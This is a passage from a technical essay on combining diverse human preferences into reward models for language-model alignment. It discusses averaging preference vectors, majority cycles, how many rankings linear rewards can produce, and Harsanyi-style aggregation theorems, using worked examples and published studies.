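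This is good evidence that averaging the fitted vectors loses little if the aim is to reproduce the vote. But both the average and the election used the same fitted vectors, so the test cannot show whether those vectors describe the voters. Each voter made about 14 comparisons, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features and 20 voters, the fitted and true vectors produced the same winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. The researchers acknowledge that 14 may not be enough for accurate individual models, but expect much of the error to cancel out in the average. That would improve the collective decision, but not the measurement of how far apart the voters are.

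### Food donations and donor hearts

Other projects have asked fewer people many more questions each. WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues described in 2019, helped a Pittsburgh charity called 412 Food Rescue decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each donation. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees took part as voters, and many of them answered up to 100 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on WeBuildAI, report that the fitted models predicted the voters' answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

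WeBuildAI combined the stakeholders' preferences by Borda count (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*). A Borda count uses only rankings, so if Ana's vector in the painkiller example were ten times longer, B would still win, but the average vector would switch to A.

For the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues report how much the fitted weights varied between people. Each of the 26 participants, who came from academic communities, has six weights that sum to one:

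| What the participant wants more of | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Shorter journeys for donor hearts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

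Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a suitable heart harder to find. The weight participants gave these patients has a standard deviation larger than its mean, although no weight can be negative, so probably a few participants cared about them a great deal and most cared very little.

By a rough calculation from the table, the vectors of two typical participants are about 46° apart, slightly less than the 53° between Ben and Cal. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the differences between options point equally often in every direction, two people whose vectors are θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of all pairs of options. Ben and Cal would disagree on 30% of pairs, Ana and Ben on 50%, and Ana and Cal on 80%. Two typical participants in the heart study would disagree on about 26%. They would probably disagree on a larger share of the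 survey's own questions, because each question traded a gain on one measure against a loss on another.

Part of this distance is probably error, since even a participant's own vector contradicted 20% of their definite answers to the check questions. When Zilberstein and colleagues added large random errors to simulated answers, the fitted vector could differ from the true one by up to about 20°. The method may also understate some differences, because it does not allow negative weights and so cannot place two participants more than 90° apart. The Swiss study has the same restriction, so neither study could have found two people as opposed as Ana and Cal, one of whom wants more of what the other wants less of.

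Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' vectors and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation based on transplant records from April to December 2019, their policy achieved 95% of the score of an ideal allocation made with knowledge of the future, while current US policy achieved 66%.

These percentages depend on the average vector, so they don't show how well the policy suits each participant. But most people would probably prefer it to the current policy, whatever their exact weights, because it did better on five of the six measures. For example, it gained 10.1 life years per heart instead of 4.5. It did worse only on distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles on average instead of 610, so only someone who cared a lot about distance would object.

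Disagreement matters more when we compare the new policy with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years. That rule achieved 92%. It gained slightly more life years per heart than the new policy (10.2), but only 60.8% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients received a transplant, compared with 66.2% under the new policy. A participant who cared only about life years would choose the simple rule, and one who cared mostly about disadvantaged patients would choose the new policy.

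### Does averaging shortchange a minority?

Feffer and colleagues criticise the averaging step in the Moral Machine system. They imagine a population with two groups, in which everyone within a group has the same vector. All vectors have length one, and the differences between options again point equally often in every direction. The researchers then look only at the pairs on which the groups disagree, and ask how often the average vector sides with the minority. The answer is

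minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority).

If one Ana shares a system with two Bens, their vectors add up to (1, 2), which is 27° from Ben's vector. Ana's and Ben's vectors are 90° apart, so Ana wins 27/90, or 30%, of their disputes, although she is a third of the population. If we replace the two Bens with two Cals, the sum is (−0.6, 1.2). This is again 27° from the majority, but Ana and Cal are 143° apart, so Ana now wins only 19%. The table applies the formula to other cases:

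| Angle between the groups | Share won by a 10% minority | Share won by a one-third minority |
|---|---|---|
| 53° (as for Ben and Cal) | 9% | 32% |
| 90° (as for Ana and Ben) | 7% | 30% |
| 143° (as for Ana and Cal) | 3% | 19% |
| 180° (exact opposites) | 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, but the shortfall is small unless the groups are far apart. A one-third minority would win between 32% and 33% of disputes at 46°, the typical angle in the heart study. The criticism is therefore most serious for populations with sharply opposed values.

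The result also depends on the assumptions. If the minority's vectors were longer than the majority's, the minority would win more often. If the options varied mostly in a few directions, it could win much more or much less often. Feffer and colleagues say the problem does not simply disappear when people within a group differ, but their proof covers only uniform groups.

The Moral Machine voters probably don't fall into two such groups. With a one-third minority at right angles to the majority, the average vector would rank about 15% of all pairs differently from the majority, but Noothigattu and colleagues found a mismatch of 1.8%. This comparison is rough, because real dilemmas don't vary equally in every direction. The simulated votes in their study also contained random error, which makes weak preferences count for less in an election, much as they do in an average.

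A proportional share of disputes is also a debatable standard. If each pair were decided by majority vote, the minority would lose every dispute, so averaging treats it better than ordinary voting does. Counting disputes also ignores how much each one matters, which averaging takes into account. With vectors of length one, the average of Ana's vector and two Bens' vectors favors Ana's choice exactly when her gain in score is larger than the Bens' combined loss. Whether this is fair depends on whether we can compare one person's score with another's.

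People might also misreport their preferences. Suppose Ana truthfully reports (1, 0), but each Ben pretends to dislike detail and reports (−0.5, 0.87). The three reports add up to about (0, 1.73), which points in the same direction as Ben's true vector, so the Bens win every dispute. Ana cannot improve the outcome by changing her report. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this if it knows what the minority reports. So in any stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, there may be no stable outcome.

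People would need to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average is to misreport this effectively. They could plausibly know that in a public consultation on organ allocation, but that is much less plausible for paid annotators who each see a small sample of responses.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately gives people no reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the vector of one randomly chosen person also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives the minority its proportional share on average. However, its result depends heavily on chance, and they acknowledge that it may be unsuitable for major decisions.

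### People who judge language-model output

The evidence is weaker for the annotators whose choices train language models. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used a public dataset in which identified workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, together with a reward model, and used these lists to split the workers into two groups. A reward model trained on everyone's choices matched the workers' choices 52.1% of the time, while separate models for the two groups did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

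Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of these models learned much about what the workers wanted. A gain of about one percentage point is also weak evidence that the groups differ. The similarities between workers are no more convincing. In an earlier run with lists of eight numbers, the researchers noted that some workers were highly similar, and the closest pair scored 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. But among 21 random lists of that length, we would expect about one of the 210 pairs to score at least that high. With 16 numbers and the same number of workers, the highest similarity the researchers noted was 0.45, which is also unremarkable for random lists.

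Better data might reveal clear differences between people. Zhang and colleagues found that many disagreements are over the length of a response, which suggests that such differences exist. But researchers would have to repeat questions, as in Saravanan and colleagues' method, to learn how much of the disagreement lasts.

It is also unclear how many dimensions are needed to describe how annotators differ. In the studies of trains, driverless cars and hearts, the researchers chose the features in advance, so the number of weights depends on what they chose to measure. The travellers' three weights, for example, don't show that people vary in only three ways. With thousands of unlabelled features, as in a language model's reward layer, two people's vectors could be far apart in directions that hardly affect any real choice.

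## Would richer features or a nonlinear reward remove the problem?

Developers can add features to a reward model or replace its weighted sum with a nonlinear function, such as a neural network. These changes can help if a weighted sum doesn't accurately describe even one person's preferences, or if the model has too few features to produce the ranking people want. They don't help if people disagree in a way that no single score can express, because the model still gives each response one score.

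### What a weighted sum leaves out

A linear reward fixes the rate at which features trade off against each other. For a user with the vector (1, 2), one extra unit of caution makes up for two lost units of detail, however much of each the response already has.

Many people weigh features nonlinearly. In the kidney patient interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear versions of a feature. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others gave weight to dependents only if they were young.

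A feature's value can also depend on the other features. Suppose a user wants warnings in a detailed answer but not in a short one. If the first feature is detail and the second is warnings, this user prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), and (0, 0) to (0, 1). The differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, so by Gordan's theorem no preference vector fits both choices. Decision theorists say that such preferences violate preferential independence, which requires that a person's ranking of the levels of one feature not depend on the other features. The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point in 1903, when he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

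Some people also put one consideration strictly ahead of the rest. They may think, for example, that an assistant must never reveal a stranger's medical history, however useful the answer would be. If usefulness has no upper limit, a linear reward will eventually let it outweigh any finite penalty for breaching privacy. Even a nonlinear reward cannot represent strict priority if both features vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Each level of the more important feature would need its own interval of scores, but there are uncountably many levels and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on a line. This matters less for language models, because there are only finitely many responses of limited length, so a large enough penalty works. In the kidney interviews, some people treated fairness as a constraint of this kind, while others treated it as one factor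 among several.

The usual reply is that developers can build such structure into the features, as with "detail squared" earlier. For the user who wants warnings only in detailed answers, we can add "detail × caution" as a third feature. The differences become (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and the vector (0, −1, 2) satisfies both choices. For a threshold, we can add a feature that is 1 if a patient has any dependents and 0 otherwise. This works in principle, but it can add many more weights to learn. A reward layer with 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairwise products, each needing its own weight.

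In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) learn the extra structure from a person's choices instead of adding every possible feature. Their model first edits each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and the edit can depend on the other features. It then combines the edited features using a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. The model matched or beat the accuracy of earlier models on kidney decisions. But Cousins and colleagues fit the edits separately for each person, because people's shortcuts differ too much for one model to easily describe a whole population.

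People may also disagree about the features themselves. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses a distinction from philosophy between thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate with little description, and thick concepts such as "cruel" or "honest", which both describe and evaluate. If two people disagree about whether a blunt answer is cruel, a shared "cruelty" feature will be wrong for one of them whatever weights we use.

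Some shortcuts defeat every reward. Cousins and colleagues mention people who simply count the features that favour each patient. Suppose someone does this with three patients, and thinks that more is better on every feature:

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Z | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a person prefers whichever of two options is better on more features. If Y beats X on two features out of three, Z beats Y on two, and X beats Z on two, no reward function, linear or nonlinear, can represent this person's preferences, because no set of scores can put Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z. It is unclear how common such choices are. Li cites a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference, and links this to their uncertainty.

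### How many rankings can a vector produce?

Even if everyone's preferences are consistent, a linear reward may be unable to produce the ranking they want. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the simplest case, in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. If that feature is detail, a positive weight ranks the most detailed response first and a negative weight ranks it last, but the middle response always comes second. The reward can therefore produce only two of the six possible rankings, and neither suits someone who prefers a moderate amount of detail.

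If we add "detail squared" as a second feature, the responses become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). They no longer lie on a line, and all six rankings become realizable. A nonlinear reward can achieve something similar without new features. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in ℝᵈ*, count the rankings that arise when voters rank candidates by distance from an ideal point. For three equally spaced points on a line there are four, because the middle point can come first or second but never last. The two approaches are closely related. If p is the ideal amount of detail, then

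−(x − p)² = 2px − x² − p²,

which is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weight on x² is always negative here, and allowing it to be positive gives the other two rankings.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many rankings are realizable in general. The count, Q(n, d), is the number of ways an art judge could rank n paintings by taking weighted sums of d attributes. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. Each pair of paintings creates a boundary in the space of preference vectors, and the boundaries divide this space into cones, one for each realizable ranking. Adding another painting creates n new boundaries, each of which splits Q(n, d − 1) cones in two. Therefore

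Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d − 1).

For four responses and two features, this gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Here are the counts for ten responses, from *A087644*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences:

| Features | Realizable rankings of ten responses | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
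| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

In general, every ranking of n responses is possible once there are at least n − 1 features. With fewer features, the positions of the responses determine which rankings are impossible. Cover points out that a point inside a triangle formed by three others can never come first or last. In the painkiller example, a response at (0.5, 0.6) lies at the centre of the triangle formed by A, B and C. Its score is always the average of their three scores, so a linear reward with these two features could never rank this compromise above all three, even if everyone liked it best.

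For a fixed number of features, the number of realizable rankings grows only as a power of the number of responses, as Ge and colleagues note in their paper on axioms, while the number of possible rankings grows much faster. Cover shows that, with d features and n responses, a random ranking is as likely to be realizable as n − 2 coins are to give at most d − 1 tails, if their probabilities of heads are 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/n. When n is large, almost all of these coins land tails, so a random ranking is unlikely to be realizable unless there are nearly as many features as responses. A reward model built on Gemma 2B has 2,048 features, so it can produce any ranking of 2,049 responses in general position, but almost none of the possible rankings of 2,100.

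This may exaggerate the problem, because people's rankings are not random. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* tests a linear reward on data from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. The researchers combined 500 questions at a time, giving 2,000 statements with 768 features each. They dropped some majority verdicts to remove cycles, then searched for a vector that contradicted as few of the remaining verdicts as possible. On average, the vector they found contradicted 1.4% of them, while the one fitted with Bradley–Terry contradicted 17.5%.

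The search clearly beat the standard method, but the close fit is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. By a count similar to Cover's, 768 weights are usually enough to reproduce arbitrary rankings of four statements on about 400 separate questions. We should therefore expect a close fit on 500 questions, especially since the researchers measured it on the same data they used to find the vector.

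The paper also considers adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward. In the example with one feature, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle response put that response first. Such corrections make any ranking possible, but a developer cannot know the correction for a response that nobody has judged. A neural network avoids this problem by computing the reward from the response itself, and a large enough network can give any finite set of distinct responses any scores. But this flexibility doesn't guarantee good training. The paper reports that polynomial rewards of limited degree fail some basic voting requirements under the usual training methods.

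### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose a new user, Dan, replaces Ben. Dan dislikes warnings and doesn't care about detail, so his vector is (0, −1). He, Ana and Cal compare three new responses:

| | P = (1, 0.4) | Q = (0.5, 1) | R = (0, 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | P, Q, R |
| Cal (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.56 | 0.2 | 0 | Q, R, P |
| Dan (0, −1) | −0.4 | −1 | 0 | R, P, Q |

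Ana and Dan prefer P to Q, Ana and Cal prefer Q to R, and Cal and Dan prefer R to P, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. No reward, linear or nonlinear, can match all three majorities, because it would have to score P above Q, Q above R and R above P. Richer features cannot help, because each person already has a linear reward that describes their preferences perfectly.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. When there is no cycle, we can use the number of majority contests each response wins as its reward.

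A reward can still maximise collective welfare when preferences form a cycle. P has the highest total score, at 0.04, compared with 0 for R and −0.3 for Q, even though Cal and Dan prefer R to P.

Liu and colleagues also study how common cycles are. With three responses there are six possible rankings, and a population can divide among them in any proportions. In a simulation, about 6% of these divisions produced a cycle. For n responses, they prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

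1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The theorem needs at least three annotators, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses. The rankings can be equally likely or can follow the Luce model, in which an annotator fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed positive limits. In the Luce version the constants depend on these limits and on the number of annotators.

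Cycles become so likely because each separate group of three responses is another chance for one to occur. If three annotators rank the responses at random, any given group of three has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle. Thirty responses make ten separate groups, and the groups are independent, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses it is above 99%.

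This argument works only if people's rankings in one group are independent of their rankings in another, and they aren't if preferences depend on a few shared features. For example, majority votes among Ana, Ben and Cal never produce a cycle, even over a million responses. Ben's vector equals 4/3 of Ana's plus 5/3 of Cal's, so whenever Ana and Cal agree on a pair, Ben agrees with them. When they disagree, Ben's vote decides the majority. The majority ranking is therefore always Ben's. If Dan replaces Ben, nobody's vector is a positive combination of the other two, and cycles become possible.

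The theorem therefore doesn't show that cycles are nearly certain in real populations. People probably differ in more than two ways, which makes a permanent middle person like Ben unlikely, but they also don't rank responses at random. The theorem also includes cycles among responses that the model would hardly ever write. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so a developer who wanted only the best response could choose the fourth. They still see the result as a reason to model pairwise preferences directly, without a scalar reward.

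### Does adding features only move the error?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how the features affect the training loss that such disagreement adds. They assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own rewards. For any two responses, let p be the average probability, across people, of choosing the first one. A reward model that assigns them rewards r₁ and r₂ estimates p as q = σ(r₁ − r₂). Its excess loss is how much its training loss exceeds that of a predictor that outputs the exact p for every pair.

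A reward model must give the same reward to responses with identical features. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. Then

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score. The split is exact because log(p/q) = log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q). Since q is the same for all pairs with identical features, we can replace p with its average, p̃, when we average the second part.

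Dong and colleagues illustrate this using three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of choices favour the first over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first.

Suppose the reward model uses only the first feature. It then can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it must give each a 50% chance of beating the other. Against the second response, one of them wins 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3, which averages to 1/2. Every p̃ is therefore 1/2, and a reward that scores all responses equally matches these probabilities exactly. The agreement cost is zero, and all of the excess loss is embedding loss.

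If the model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses, so the embedding loss is zero. To predict each probability of 2/3, the gap between the two rewards would have to equal the log-odds, log(2/3 ÷ 1/3) = log 2. Around the cycle, the three gaps would then add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But the gaps between any three numbers taken in a circle must sum to zero:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

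The model again does best by scoring all three responses equally. On comparisons between different responses, its loss is 0.693, while a perfect predictor's would be 0.637. The excess loss is 0.057 with either set of features, so the extra feature doesn't improve the predictions. It only turns all of the embedding loss into agreement cost.

The agreement cost can be positive even without a majority cycle. For Ana, Ben and Cal's original three responses, the pooled log-odds around the circle sum to about 0.03 instead of zero, so no reward can match their pooled choice probabilities exactly, though the error is tiny.

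Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of this sum. In their example, the bound is just under a third of the actual cost. It applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the pooled preferences. They also show that as features are added, their lower bound on the embedding loss falls while their lower bound on cycles rises. They conclude that very small and very large sets of features can both be worse than a set of intermediate size.

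However, adding features while keeping the existing ones cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model can ignore the new features and use any reward that was available before. For the best reward, the agreement cost can therefore grow by no more than the embedding loss shrinks. Extra features can still do harm if there is too little data or the training is imperfect.

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi types, and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They turned the data into pairwise preferences, described the items with pretrained language models, and gave a single reward to each group of items that the features could not distinguish. As the number of features increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number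 of features. They plot the losses without listing values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Adding features in this way would not make a perfectly fitted reward worse, so the intermediate minimum probably reflects how the rewards were obtained. The clearest example is in the tests of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In those tests, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, instead of finding the best reward for each set of features.

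They also ask whether training the features and the reward together would find the best balance. They model this as a series of rounds, each of which fits a reward and then makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. They prove that the process can settle down only if the reward is the same for every response in the data, and so no longer expresses any preference. In a synthetic test of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased. Each round starts from the previous round's responses, with no penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Standard RLHF includes such a penalty, so the result may not carry over to it.

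## When can an average vector stand for a whole population?

If people's scores are linear and comparable with one another, an average preference vector ranks responses exactly by average welfare, even when people disagree about everything. Whether its ranking also matches majority preferences depends on how people's vectors are distributed. Before averaging, a developer has to decide how long each vector should be, because people's choices don't determine its length.

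### The total is exact

Adding people's vectors adds their scores, as we saw with Ana, Ben and Cal. The same holds if a developer gives each person i a weight wᵢ, according to how much that person's welfare should count. If the aggregate vector is v̄ = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, then for every response with feature vector x,

v̄ · x = w₁(v₁ · x) + … + wₙ(vₙ · x).

The aggregate vector therefore ranks all responses, including those nobody has judged, by weighted total welfare. This works even if people care about different features, because we can put everyone's features in one list and give each person a weight of zero on the features they ignore.

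The length of the aggregate vector doesn't affect this ranking, but it can affect how often a model follows it. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the aggregate vector's scores. The average of Ana's, Ben's and Cal's vectors is about (0.07, 0.53), which favours B over A by 0.47, so the model chooses B only 61% of the time. If we make the vector ten times longer, it chooses B 99% of the time. Total welfare approaches its maximum as the vector gets longer. If we multiply the vector by ν, and m is the smallest nonzero gap between the two original scores in any pair, welfare falls short of the maximum by a fraction of at most 2e^(−νm).

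### Why unanimity leads to a weighted sum

Vectors can be combined in many other ways, such as by taking the median of each weight. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had listed conditions for consistent preferences over lotteries. For example, someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q should also prefer a coin toss between p and a third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. A person who meets all the conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

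Harsanyi assumed that both individual and collective preferences meet these conditions. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. It follows that the collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. According to Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors found several correct ones.

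With two features, we can see why the theorem is true. Add a response D = (0.5, 0.2) to the painkiller example. A coin toss between A and B has the same expected features, (0.5, 0.5), as a coin toss between C and D. Ana, Ben and Cal are therefore all indifferent between the two coin tosses, and by Pareto indifference the collective must be too. This fixes its score for D:

score(D) = score(A) + score(B) − score(C).

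By the same reasoning, the collective's scores for A, B and C determine its score for every other response. Whatever those three scores are, some weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's scores, plus a constant, matches them, so it must also match the collective's scores for all other responses.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, which would count a person's gain as a loss. To rule these out, we need a condition on choices where some people gain and nobody loses. A lemma by the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, closely related to Gordan's theorem, shows what this requires of an aggregate vector w. Exactly one of these is true:

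1. w = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ for some weights λᵢ ≥ 0.
2. Some difference d satisfies vᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every person i, but w · d < 0.

In the second case, there is a change that nobody dislikes but that lowers the score under the aggregate vector. If differences between responses can point in any direction, some pair of responses differs by this change or by a smaller one in the same direction. An aggregate vector that never lowers the score for a change nobody dislikes must therefore be a nonnegative combination of people's vectors.

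The proof is geometric. The nonnegative combinations form a cone. If w lies outside it and p is the point in the cone nearest to w, then d = p − w has a nonnegative dot product with every vector in the cone and a negative one with w.

The Pareto principle is slightly weaker, because it applies only when everyone strictly prefers one response. But if everyone strictly likes some change, adding a little of it to d gives a change that everyone strictly likes and the aggregate vector still scores negatively. If no such change exists, as with Ana, Cal and Dan, any vector satisfies the Pareto principle.

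The condition that differences can point in any direction matters. Among A, B and C, Ana disagrees with Ben and Cal about every pair, so the Pareto principle doesn't exclude any ranking. Lotteries change this, because the expected features of lotteries over the three responses fill a triangle, and differences within a triangle point in every direction. Compare C with a lottery that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The difference is (0.1, 0.2), so Ana gains 0.1, Ben 0.2 and Cal 0.04. The vector (0.6, −0.8), which rewards detail and penalises caution, scores this difference at −0.1, so it ranks the option that all three prefer lower. Such comparisons are natural for language models because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, they already respond randomly, and we can treat probability distributions over responses as the options.

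The number of people and features affects how much unanimity restricts the aggregate vector. The nonnegative combinations of Ana's, Ben's and Cal's vectors cover every direction from 0° to 143°. These include each person's own vector, so a rule that always returned Ana's would satisfy the Pareto principle. With 26 people and 2,048 features, the aggregate vector must lie in a space of at most 26 dimensions, which rules out almost all directions. With thousands of annotators, there may be no change that all of them like, in which case unanimity doesn't restrict the aggregate vector at all.

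Developers can only estimate people's vectors, so an aggregate vector will probably violate unanimity slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still approximately holds, because a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is close to a weighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proves a similar result for random individual choices. In its setting, a planner respects a version of the Pareto principle if and only if the planner is a weighted utilitarian.

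### When the average also agrees with majorities

The average vector can maximise the users' total score and still go against the majority. For example, a difference of (1, −0.1) is a large gain in detail for a small loss of caution. The three users' vectors sum to (0.2, 1.6), which gives this difference a positive score of 0.04, but Ben and Cal both oppose it. The average vector points at 83°, while Ben's vector, which always matches the majority, points at 90°. If differences are equally likely to point in every direction, the two vectors disagree on about 4% of pairs.

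Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, found a condition under which one vector ranks every pair of options as the majority does. Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, calls it a "total" median property. A vector m has this property if every flat boundary through m leaves half of the population's vectors on each side. The result also requires that when two people agree about a pair, anyone whose vector lies between theirs agrees too. Linear scores always meet this requirement, because if two vectors both give A a higher score than B, so does any mixture of them.

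The simplest case is a population symmetric around its average m, so that for each person with vector v there is another with vector 2m − v. For any difference d between two responses, these two people's scores add to 2(m · d). If m gives a response the higher score, at least one person in each pair must favour it, so no majority can oppose it.

This condition is very demanding. Suppose three people each care about one feature, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If one option differs from another by (3, −1, −1), its total score is higher by 1, but two of the three people oppose it. No other vector agrees with every majority either, because the majority preferences of these three people can form a Condorcet cycle. Demange argues that the conditions are so strong that they most likely fail when people differ in several ways. Even if a population meets them, a change in one person's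 preferences will typically create cycles.

We can get a more robust result if we allow the chosen outcome to lose some majority votes. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) show in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win the support of 64% of voters against the mean voter's favourite outcome.

The 64% figure applies when people's vectors have a log-concave density, which means that the logarithm of the density is concave. The density halfway between two vectors must then be at least the geometric mean of the densities at those vectors. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions are log-concave. A population with two separate camps does not have a log-concave density, because too few people are between the camps.

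The bound follows from two facts. First, if v has a log-concave density, so does the score v · d for any difference d, by a theorem of András Prékopa, whose work Caplin and Nalebuff use in their proof. Second, Fradelizi, Gavalakis and Rapaport (2026) note in *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality* that a log-concave variable is at or above its mean with probability at least 1/e, or 36.8%. If the average person favours a response, the mean of v · d is positive, so at least 36.8% of people have a positive score and favour it too. At most 63.2% can oppose it, regardless of the number of features.

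Opposition can get close to this limit. Suppose each person has six nonnegative weights that sum to one, as in the heart transplant study, and that all such sets of weights are equally common. The average person then weighs the six measures equally. Consider an option that is slightly more than five units better on the first measure and one unit worse on each of the other five. The average person narrowly favours it, but about 60% of the population, or 1 − (5/6)⁵, give the first measure a weight below about 1/6 and oppose it.

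Whether the theorem applies depends on how developers scale the vectors. Vectors of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere, so they cannot have a log-concave density. Scaling the weights to sum to one avoids this problem, as the example shows, but it is suitable only if nobody has negative weights. Votes don't depend on the vectors' lengths, so developers may choose any scaling that makes the density log-concave. The guarantee then covers the average of the rescaled vectors, which may point in a different direction from the average of the originals.

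The Swiss train travellers illustrate how opposition can exceed the 64% bound when people form clusters. If everyone has their group's fitted weights, the average weights are about 0.18 for time, 0.13 for cost and 0.69 for comfort. Suppose one route is better than another by 1 on time efficiency and worse by 0.1 on comfort. The average favours it by 0.11, but the comfort group, 68% of the travellers, opposes it. The real opposition may be smaller because the fitting procedure exaggerated the differences between groups.

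### When the average cancels

Suppose half the population has the vector (0.96, 0.28) and the other half has (−0.96, 0.28). Everyone cares over three times as much about detail as about caution, but half want more detail and half want less. The average is (0, 0.28), which gives detail no weight.

This population is symmetric around its average, so a majority never prefers the response that the average ranks lower. The average also ranks responses correctly by total benefit, since one group's gain from extra detail equals the other's loss. But it ranks them by caution alone, which is nobody's main concern. Adding one person who likes detail to a population of 100 makes those who like detail the majority whenever the two groups disagree, while the average moves only to about (0.01, 0.28). The average now ranks many pairs differently from the majority. For example, most people prefer a response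 with one unit more detail and 0.1 less caution, but the average ranks it lower.

If everyone's vector has length 1, a short average is a sign of disagreement. The average has length 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the vectors cancel completely. Its length is 0.28 for this population and 0.54 for Ana, Ben and Cal.

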